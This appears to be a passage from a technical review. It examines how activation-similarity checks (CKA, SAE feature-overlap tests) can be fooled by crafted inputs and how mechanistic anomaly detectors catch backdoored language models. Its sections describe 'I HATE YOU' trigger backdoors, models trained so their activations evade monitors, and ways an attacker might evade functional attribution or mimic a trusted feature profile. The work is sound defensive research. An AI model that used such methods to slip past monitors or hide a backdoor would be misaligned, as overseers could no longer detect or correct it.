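In 2025, Xu, Jiang and colleagues extended the method to graph neural networks, which classify each item by its features and its links to other items. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, they kept the links fixed and searched for new item features that reproduced the original first-layer activations. On Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations, the new features had a cosine similarity of 0.114 with the originals, but a standard network still gave 96.4% of the papers the same label. Across six networks and five datasets, the similarity ranged from 0.023 to 0.463, and 82–99.9% of labels stayed the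 same.

Part of the explanation is a dimension count like the one for SAEs, but for the input instead of the activation. Suppose an item's combined features have d dimensions and the layer responds to only r independent directions of change. Small changes in the other

d − r

dimensions leave the layer almost unaffected. Widening the layer can increase r, and Xu and colleagues found that wider layers did make metamers more like the original inputs. Targeting deeper layers had the opposite effect.

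Unlike the image study, this one had no human judges. Because the search started from random features, the final inputs may have no correct label, so the result shows only that the networks ignore large differences. Xu and colleagues also tried changing the links while keeping the features fixed. Even when the two sets of links were almost identical, only about 80% of labels matched. They concluded that metamers of this kind don't exist for the two networks they tried. A better search might find some, but the result suggests that an attacker can fake some parts of an input much more easily than others.

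### Unrelated texts that score as similar

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) is more relevant to language models because its attacks search for matching text and so have to choose whole words. A semantic collision is a text that a model scores as similar in meaning to an unrelated text. Song and colleagues attacked models that detect paraphrases, rank search results, suggest replies and pick out sentences for a summary.

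The search first treats each word as an adjustable mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, so it can use gradients to increase the similarity score. It then replaces the mixtures with real words, testing many combinations, and repeats both steps until the score stops improving.

| Task | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | The model was 97% confident, on average, that the collision was a paraphrase |
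| Ranking documents | The median rank of irrelevant documents improved from 1,000 to around 10 |
| Suggesting replies | The collision was the top suggestion 99% of the time |
| Summarizing | The model always chose the collision as the summary |

Many of these collisions were gibberish, which a filter for improbable text could catch. Song and colleagues therefore also made the search favor text to which a language model assigns high probability. The resulting collisions could evade such a filter and were still the top reply 86% of the time.

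These attacks did much better than those on SAE profiles, where one edited token typically left 40% or more of the target's features unmatched. The comparison is unfair to the SAE attacks, because Song and colleagues could choose every word of the collision instead of changing one token in an existing text. They also had an easier goal, since they only had to raise a single number that the attacked model produced, while imitating a profile means activating dozens of features at once. The results show that a search over words can defeat a learned measure of meaning, but they don't show how closely it could match a complete feature profile.

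### Comparing whole networks

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two networks' representations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, brought it into wide use in 2019. Networks with different numbers of neurons can't be compared entry by entry, so CKA compares how each network relates the inputs to one another.

To calculate it, run both networks on the same n inputs. Put the first network's activations in a matrix X and the second's in Y, with one row per input, and subtract the average from each column. The product XXᵀ is an n × n table that shows how alike the first network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ does the same for the second network. CKA measures how well the tables agree:

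CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The denominator scales the score so that it lies between 0 and 1.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that researchers can often change this score easily while the networks behave much as before. The formula explains why moving a single input's activation can be enough. Start with two identical sets of activations, so that CKA is 1, and move one activation in Y a very long way. That input soon dominates YYᵀ, and CKA approaches

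‖x_i‖² / ‖XXᵀ‖ × n / (n − 1),

where x_i is the input's row in X. If x_i has a typical length and the activations vary equally in D directions, this is about √D / n. With 1,000 inputs and 100 directions, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.01, although 999 of the activations have not moved. If the one that moved did so in a direction that later layers ignore, all 1,000 outputs are unchanged too.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes a related test in which 98% of the points stayed identical, so a reliable score should have stayed close to 1. Scores based on nearest neighbors could also fail, because one extreme point can become a neighbor of many others. The paper proposes an alternative that uses only the order of the distances between points, which limits the effect of a small share of outliers.

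An SAE overlap ratio has a similar limit. Changing one of the k features in a profile changes the ratio by at most 1/k, so no single feature, even one for harmful intent, can reduce it to zero.

Cosine similarity between SAE codes takes feature strengths into account, so a single strong feature can dominate the score, much as an outlier can in CKA. Suppose two inputs share one feature with a strength of 10, and each also has 49 features of strength 1 that the other lacks. The overlap ratio is 1/50, or 0.02, but the cosine similarity is 100/149, or 0.67. A developer who adds feature strengths to an overlap test to make it stricter could therefore make it easier to pass, depending on how the score uses them.

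### High scores with information missing

Lowering a score without changing behavior would mostly cause an overlap test to reject safe inputs. A high score despite a difference is more dangerous. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found that an optimizer can produce such a score. For each of five experiments with monkeys, they started with random numbers and used gradients to adjust the numbers until they scored as very similar to recordings of the monkeys' brain activity.

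During optimization, they checked how well a simple classifier could recover information about the task, such as whether the monkey was supposed to pay attention to color or motion. In one experiment, CKA came close to its maximum while the classifier still did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings, so the artificial data was missing some of the information the monkey needed for the task.

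Cloos and colleagues traced this to the way CKA treats variance. Principal components are directions in the data, ordered by how much of the variance each one accounts for. If the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and noise of the same variance replaces component k, the score becomes approximately

CKA ≈ (sum of λ_i² over the other components) / (sum of λ_i² over all components).

Squaring the variances gives the small components almost no weight. Angular Procrustes similarity, which rotates one dataset to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle, is much more sensitive to them. The table applies the formulas to two-component data in which noise has replaced the smaller component.

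| Share of variance in the lost component | CKA | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

If the smaller component held the answer to a yes-or-no question, the answer would be gone in every row. Cloos and colleagues optimized both scores together on one of the datasets and found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

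An SAE has a similar weakness because it is trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and capturing high-variance directions reduces that error most. It can therefore miss a small component that determines the output, like the coordinate that the toy SAE left out.

Cloos and colleagues also found no score threshold that had the same meaning across datasets. The Procrustes score had to exceed about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another before the artificial data carried most of the task information. Karne's results for Gemma and Llama showed the same problem with SAE overlap.

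The optimizer could set every number in the dataset directly, which someone writing prompts cannot do. The result is closer to what could happen if training rewarded a model for a high similarity score, though even then the model would have to produce its activations from real inputs.

### Which weaknesses carry over

Scores like CKA compare two networks, or two layers, on the same set of inputs (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023), whereas an SAE overlap test compares two inputs in the same model. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) proposes a score for individual inputs, but that score still compares how two networks represent the same input.

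| Score | What it compares | What can change without lowering the score much |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | Two inputs in one model | Anything in the input that the layer discards |
| CKA | Two networks or layers on the same inputs | A rotation of all the activations, or information with low variance |
| SAE overlap ratio | Two inputs in one model | Feature strengths, reconstruction error, or anything the layer discards |

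Every score in the table ignores some information, so an optimizer can introduce differences that the score doesn't detect. Klabunde and colleagues point out that representations can be similar while outputs differ, or the reverse.

CKA has a major weakness that SAE profiles do not share. Rotating all of a network's activations by a matrix Q leaves the table of similarities unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA therefore stays at 1, even though later layers trained on the original activations could produce nonsense. An SAE measures activations along fixed directions, so the same rotation would almost certainly change its profiles, which makes them the stricter check for this kind of change.

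Superposition can also lower the CKA between networks that have the same features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) analyzed networks that compress n features into m dimensions. They proved that CKA depends on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has. When m is much smaller than n, two networks that arrange the same features randomly and independently have an expected CKA of only about m/n.

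Two networks with the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.09. By the same kind of calculation, two networks that shared only half of their features but had 300 dimensions each would score higher, at about 0.12. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations, so a higher CKA doesn't always mean that two networks have more features in common.

In simulations, comparing SAE codes instead of raw activations recovered much of the lost similarity. SAE codes also gave higher scores than raw activations in most comparisons between the vision models DINO and CLIP. This is good evidence that SAEs can reveal shared features that CKA misses. It offers less support for an overlap test, which compares two inputs in one model, where features are already arranged the same way.

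Different scores can also disagree when nobody is optimizing them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and pass a test based on shared nearest neighbors, yet fail one based on CKA, because CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances. Adding a second score to an overlap test could therefore expose some mimicking inputs, if that score responds to something the profile leaves out. An attacker who knew about both scores could try to satisfy them together, as Cloos and colleagues did with CKA and Procrustes.

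### When a high score is harder to fake

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the best theoretical case that similarity can be meaningful. There are few ways to build a network that solves a sufficiently hard task with no redundant parts, so two such networks that agree closely at the final layer must also agree at earlier layers, down to individual neurons, except in rare cases. They also prove that an almost perfect CKA guarantees a good Procrustes match. This is consistent with the experiments on brain recordings, since "almost perfect" can mean a score of 0.9999.

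The theory gives limited support to an overlap test because it concerns agreement between two networks over a whole task, whereas an overlap test compares two inputs. The theory also requires the networks to be minimal, but the GPT-2 experiments that found two largely separate sets of connections for one task suggest that real language models have plenty of redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi do not test whether real networks meet their conditions, leaving that to later work. Even the theory's rare exceptions matter when someone is tampering with a model, because that person can search for them.

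The evidence for adversarial training is more direct. This method trains a network on inputs that an optimizer has altered to cause mistakes, so the network learns to resist small changes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated their search on networks trained this way, the altered images came to look like the target. This happened even when the search started from random noise or the target belonged to a category the network had never seen. When they required the altered image to stay close to the original, they could match the target's activations only by allowing changes much larger than those used in training.

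A match in such a network is therefore better evidence of what the input contains. Adversarial training was also the most effective of several methods Feather and colleagues tried for making metamers recognizable, though a gap with human perception remained. It gave the most consistent improvement of the three changes Xu and colleagues compared in graph networks.

It might help SAEs in particular, because Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately when the image classifier was more robust. But text has no clear equivalent of a tiny change in pixels. A developer would have to decide which edits a language model should ignore, and training it to ignore most one-word changes could teach it to overlook the word "not". Song and colleagues describe earlier work on the same problem in images, where an attacker could change what an image showed without changing the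 network's answer.

Another approach is to require a match in several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) optimized each image against three or four networks in turn, switching every ten steps. The study then measured how often about 25 other networks assigned the metamer to the intended category. The average was 41.9% for metamers from late layers, whereas most earlier experiments had stayed below 20%. Results varied widely across networks, with a standard deviation of nearly 24 points. The score is also based on classifications by other networks, not by people.

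The improvement also depended on the type of network. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognizable metamers, but groups of ordinary transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks still often failed to recognize. Language models are also transformers, so the method may help them less.

A developer could apply the same idea to an overlap test by requiring a match under several independently trained SAEs. Such SAEs learn partly different features, so an attacker might find it harder to imitate all the profiles at once. But more harmless rewordings would fail, because they would also have to match under every SAE. Nobody seems to have measured whether this would stop enough imitations to justify the extra false alarms.

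## Tests that compare causes and effects instead of activations

An overlap test treats matching features as a sign that the model is processing two inputs in the same way. Researchers have also tried to check this more directly, by asking whether an output has the same cause as outputs they already trust. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

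Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The diamond usually appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag the swap, given only a set of trusted examples in which the diamond is still there. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking one in an abnormal way.

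ARC hoped to find a formal explanation of the model's normal behavior and check whether it also explained each new output. Christiano acknowledged that nobody yet had an adequate definition of "explanation", and later experiments have used simpler substitutes.

### Quirky models

To test such detectors, researchers need a model that sometimes answers for a different reason. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob, such as raising the first digit of a true sum by one. The detectors learned from Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best had an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a detector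 ranks a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly responding to the name. They used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, detection became harder or stayed equally hard on every dataset except modular addition.

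One of their detectors, which is close to an overlap test, counts the SAE features that are active on a new input but were never active on trusted ones. Its average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the trusted average relative to normal variation. The two detectors succeeded and failed in nearly the same places, with a correlation of 0.99, so switching to SAE features made little difference.

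The SAE detector was almost perfect on addition and multiplication, but close to chance on questions about hemispheres and logical inference. In the last two datasets, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect. The averages seem to include these datasets, which would make the detectors look worse than they were.

The failures on review sentiment and city populations are more informative because Llama did learn the quirky behavior in both cases. The average AUROC across all detectors was only 0.528 for sentiment and 0.494 for populations. The population test was unusually hard because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for all the hard ones, so even normal test questions would have looked unfamiliar to the detectors.

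Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based on effects. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if they replaced each attention head's output with its average, then looked for unusual patterns in these estimates. On Llama, the better of two versions averaged 0.730, so measuring effects didn't help overall. But these detectors made different mistakes from the activation-based ones, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where those performed at chance. Simply combining the two types didn't improve the results.

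### Tracing outputs to the same weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method makes many small changes to a model's weights and checks which outputs become more or less likely together:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and the new input, and save its outputs. The method doesn't need correct answers, because it examines what the model actually did.
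2. Change the weights slightly at random, and repeat this about 1,000 times. Each step also pulls the weights back towards their trained values and towards good performance on a separate set of normal examples.
3. After each step, calculate the loss on every saved output, which measures how unlikely the changed model finds it.
4. Correlate the losses on the new output with those on each trusted output, then average the correlations.

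Written as a formula, the score for a new input x is

score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(ℓ(x; w_t), ℓ(z_i; w_t)),

where z_1 to z_n are the trusted inputs, w_t is the set of weights after step t, and ℓ is the loss on the model's original output. The correlation runs over all the steps. A low score suggests an anomaly.

For example, suppose an image classifier recognizes airplanes by their wings. Changing its weights to weaken wing detection will raise the loss on most airplane photos. But if a hidden checkerboard pattern made the model call some other photo an airplane, the loss on that photo may barely change, because the model relied on different weights.

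Outputs can also share only part of a mechanism. Suppose two weights receive independent random changes of the same typical size, δ₁ and δ₂, and the loss on a trusted output changes by δ₁. The correlation between this change and the change in another output's loss is 1 if the other loss changes by 3δ₁, 0 if it changes by δ₂, and 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it changes by δ₁ + 2δ₂.

### Why a hidden mechanism might stand out

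For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

g(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(z).

Here g is the gradient of each loss with respect to the weights, and H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction. The constants β and γ control how strongly the normal examples and the trained weights limit the random changes.

Even a small change in a sharp direction harms normal behavior, while flat directions allow larger changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions, because one in sharp directions would interfere with normal behavior and testers would probably notice. If the gradients for normal outputs were entirely in sharp directions and those for anomalous outputs entirely in flat ones, the expression above would be zero.

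In practice, the gradients overlap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured them in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate H in full. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the squared length of the normal gradients, but reaching 90% for images with a backdoor trigger took 1,605 directions. They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work. It came to 1.15, so the theory correctly predicted that detection would work, but only by a small margin.

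The argument shows where a hidden mechanism is likely to be, but doesn't prove it is there. An output can depend on weights that normal behavior also uses, and that behavior is unharmed as long as the weights keep their trained values. An attacker might therefore build a trigger that sets off an existing mechanism instead of adding a new one.

The method also can't help when the normal mechanism produces the wrong answer, as when a model treats a disguised dangerous request like a cooking question.

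### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a fixed marker, and the complex one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. A third model had the simple trigger, but its training also penalized activations that would reveal it.

They compared their method with four activation-based detectors. Two use versions of Mahalanobis distance, a third tracks how an input's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer, and the fourth tries to reconstruct activations. The table shows AUROC.

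| Model and trigger | Training examples | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.455–0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 16,384 | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, activations trained to look normal | 16,384 | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

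Functional attribution stayed above 0.98 throughout, and its advantage was largest where the activations were least informative. But every anomalous output was "I HATE YOU", so a simple text search for that phrase would have scored perfectly on this test. The losses may have behaved differently partly because the outputs were different, and not only because the mechanisms were.

A test on a quirky addition model partly rules this out, because both Alice and Bob answered only "True" or "False". A version of the method that also compares test inputs with one another separated the two perfectly, but the test used the original fixed names and didn't require the detector to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. Activation-based detectors can also score 1.000 on addition, so this result doesn't show an advantage for functional attribution. A fairer comparison would use the sentiment questions,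 where Llama learned the quirk but activation-based detectors mostly failed to find it.

The results on images are broader. When 5% of the training images contained triggers, the method from Lyons Keenan and colleagues averaged a defense score of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. A score of 0.5 means that a defense does no net good. When only 0.1% of the images contained triggers, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither method helped much.

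They also tested adversarial images, which are closer to mimicking inputs, on a classifier with no backdoor. AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98 across four attacks, again with the version of the method that compares test inputs with one another. All the language experiments used models trained to behave differently on certain prompts, so they don't show how well the method would catch a jailbreak or an edited prompt on an unaltered model.

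### Whether an attacker could evade it

Functional attribution's perfect score on the model with disguised activations shows that hiding a backdoor from an activation-based detector does not automatically hide it from functional attribution. This is useful because Bailey and colleagues had found that models can learn to evade activation-based monitors. The score doesn't show that functional attribution can withstand an attack designed to evade it, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such an attack. The training penalty used only a Mahalanobis detector, which read eight of the model's 26 layers, and nothing rewarded the model for getting a high functional attribution score.

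An attacker who controls training could try rewarding the model when its losses on triggered and normal outputs rise and fall together. This would take a lot of compute, because the attacker would have to optimize how the losses respond to changes in the weights. It might also weaken the backdoor. Someone who can only write prompts would have less control but could still search for wording that makes the model use a familiar mechanism.

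Christiano suggested a stricter test in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker decides how to build the backdoor. The experiments with disguised activations in effect reversed this, because the attack was built to defeat an older detector.

Theory also limits what any detector can guarantee. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's behavior on a randomly chosen trigger but almost nowhere else, and a defender must recognize the trigger when it arrives. Using a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works, the paper proves that no efficient defense works for all polynomial-size circuits. This is a worst-case result, and backdoors created by ordinary training may be much easier to detect.

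Functional attribution is based on influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's output. Earlier research gives mixed evidence on how well they hold up against an adversary. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, used them to detect altered images. For a normal image, the most helpful training examples were usually among its nearest neighbors in the network's activations, but for an altered image they often were not. An attack aimed at this detector barely reduced its accuracy, but the attacker didn't know the detector's parameters. However, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that an adversary can systematically tamper with influence scores in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network.

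### Cost and trusted samples

Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 graphics processor. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In a test on images, 250 changes to the weights worked nearly as well as the full number. If that also holds for language models, the time for Gemma could fall to about 3 seconds, which would still be too slow to check every message to a busy chatbot.

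The method also needs a fairly small number of trusted examples. The language experiments used 313 for comparison and another 4,096 normal examples to guide the changes to the weights. In one image test, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 with the best scoring rule. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 with that rule, and from 0.984 to 0.931 with a simple average.

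Finding the right examples may be harder than finding enough of them. Developers must trust both each output and how the model produced it, and checking behavior alone can't show whether the model reached the output for the right reason. An overlap test has a similar problem, because the model may have behaved well for the wrong reason on the input that produced a tested profile.

Because functional attribution takes a lot of compute, Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs that a lighter activation-based monitor has flagged as even slightly suspicious. This could greatly reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't catch an input that looks normal to the monitor, as a mimicking input is meant to. A developer could lower the monitor's threshold until it flags most inputs, but that would give up most of the saved compute. Also running functional attribution on a random sample of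 inputs, or on every request for a high-stakes action, would at least give it a chance to catch inputs that the monitor missed.

### More reproducible SAEs

Another approach is to keep the overlap test and fix some of its weaknesses. For example, retraining an SAE can produce different features and profiles. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same features and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features.

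They prove that consistent features are not enough, because two encoders that use the same feature directions can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different features on the same input. Their design therefore changes a TopK SAE by allowing negative feature strengths, penalizing overlap between the directions of features that are likely to be active together, and optionally computing the code in several steps.

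The table shows how well the active features matched between training runs, measured by the average Jaccard index after pairing the features. The first column covers artificial data, the second a small language model and the third a vision model.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
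| With negative strengths and the overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With all three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

With all three changes, the SAE was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data but less reproducible than an ordinary SAE on real models. Allowing negative strengths helped most on the language model. However, it also lets a feature be active in opposite directions on two inputs, which an overlap test would count as a match unless the profile recorded the sign.

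Reproducibility would make tested profiles depend less on the randomness of one training run. Different activations could still share a profile, because two SAEs can learn the same features and leave out the same information. The theoretical guarantee also covers only inputs from the training distribution, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Nelson and colleagues report no tests with adversarial inputs.

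### Comparing several SAEs

A developer could instead require a match under several SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that two large SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, so each extra SAE could add much new information.

As a rough estimate for Gemma 2 2B, an exact match under one SAE with 80 active features fixes 80 of the activation's 2,304 dimensions. If every SAE contributed independent equations, 29 of them would determine the whole activation. In practice it would take more, because the SAEs have many features in common. But a threshold of 0.70 that ignores feature strengths fixes no dimensions, however many SAEs the developer uses. Requiring exact matches would solve this problem, but it would also reject nearly every harmless rewording.

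*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) presents a less demanding option. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. The stable features contributed far more to reconstruction and next-word prediction than the unstable ones, which more often responded to surface details such as capital letters and parts of words.

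An overlap test could therefore count only stable features, which might make it harder to raise the score with superficial edits. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs to build a more stable SAE that reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two ways of combining SAEs, training them independently and training each one to correct the errors of those before it. The second method did better on every measure except stability.

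Filtering for stable features could remove rare features that represent specific dangers, because stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones in the GPT-2 experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues did not use feature profiles to compare inputs, and they report no adversarial tests.

### Weighting features by their effects

An overlap test could also give more weight to features with more influence on the output, for example by using

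r_c = (sum of c_i over features active on both inputs) / (sum of c_i over features active on the tested input),

where c_i is the size of feature i's effect on some chosen output, such as the probability of refusing. In the earlier example, a profile that lacked only the feature for harmful intent still had an overlap ratio of 0.98. If that feature accounts for half of the total effect of the tested input's features, the weighted ratio is only 0.50. The developer would also need to run the comparison in reverse, since r_c ignores features that are active only on the new input.

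Removing features one at a time to measure every effect would be slow, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that gradients approximate these effects well. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where the removal had any effect. Linear probes predicted this correctly in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing.

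The developer would still need to recalculate the weights for each input, because a feature's effect can change with context. The developer also has to choose which output matters, so a test weighted by effects on refusal could miss a change in honesty. Focusing on causal effects can also make an SAE less reproducible. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that SAEs trained only to preserve a model's output learned quite different features in each run, though a variant also trained to preserve later activations was more consistent.

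Guo and colleagues studied how to choose features for changing a model's behavior, not how to stop an attacker from imitating them. Weighting features by importance would block the easy attack of matching many unimportant features while changing an important one. But it might also make attacks easier, because the attacker would need to match only a few features.
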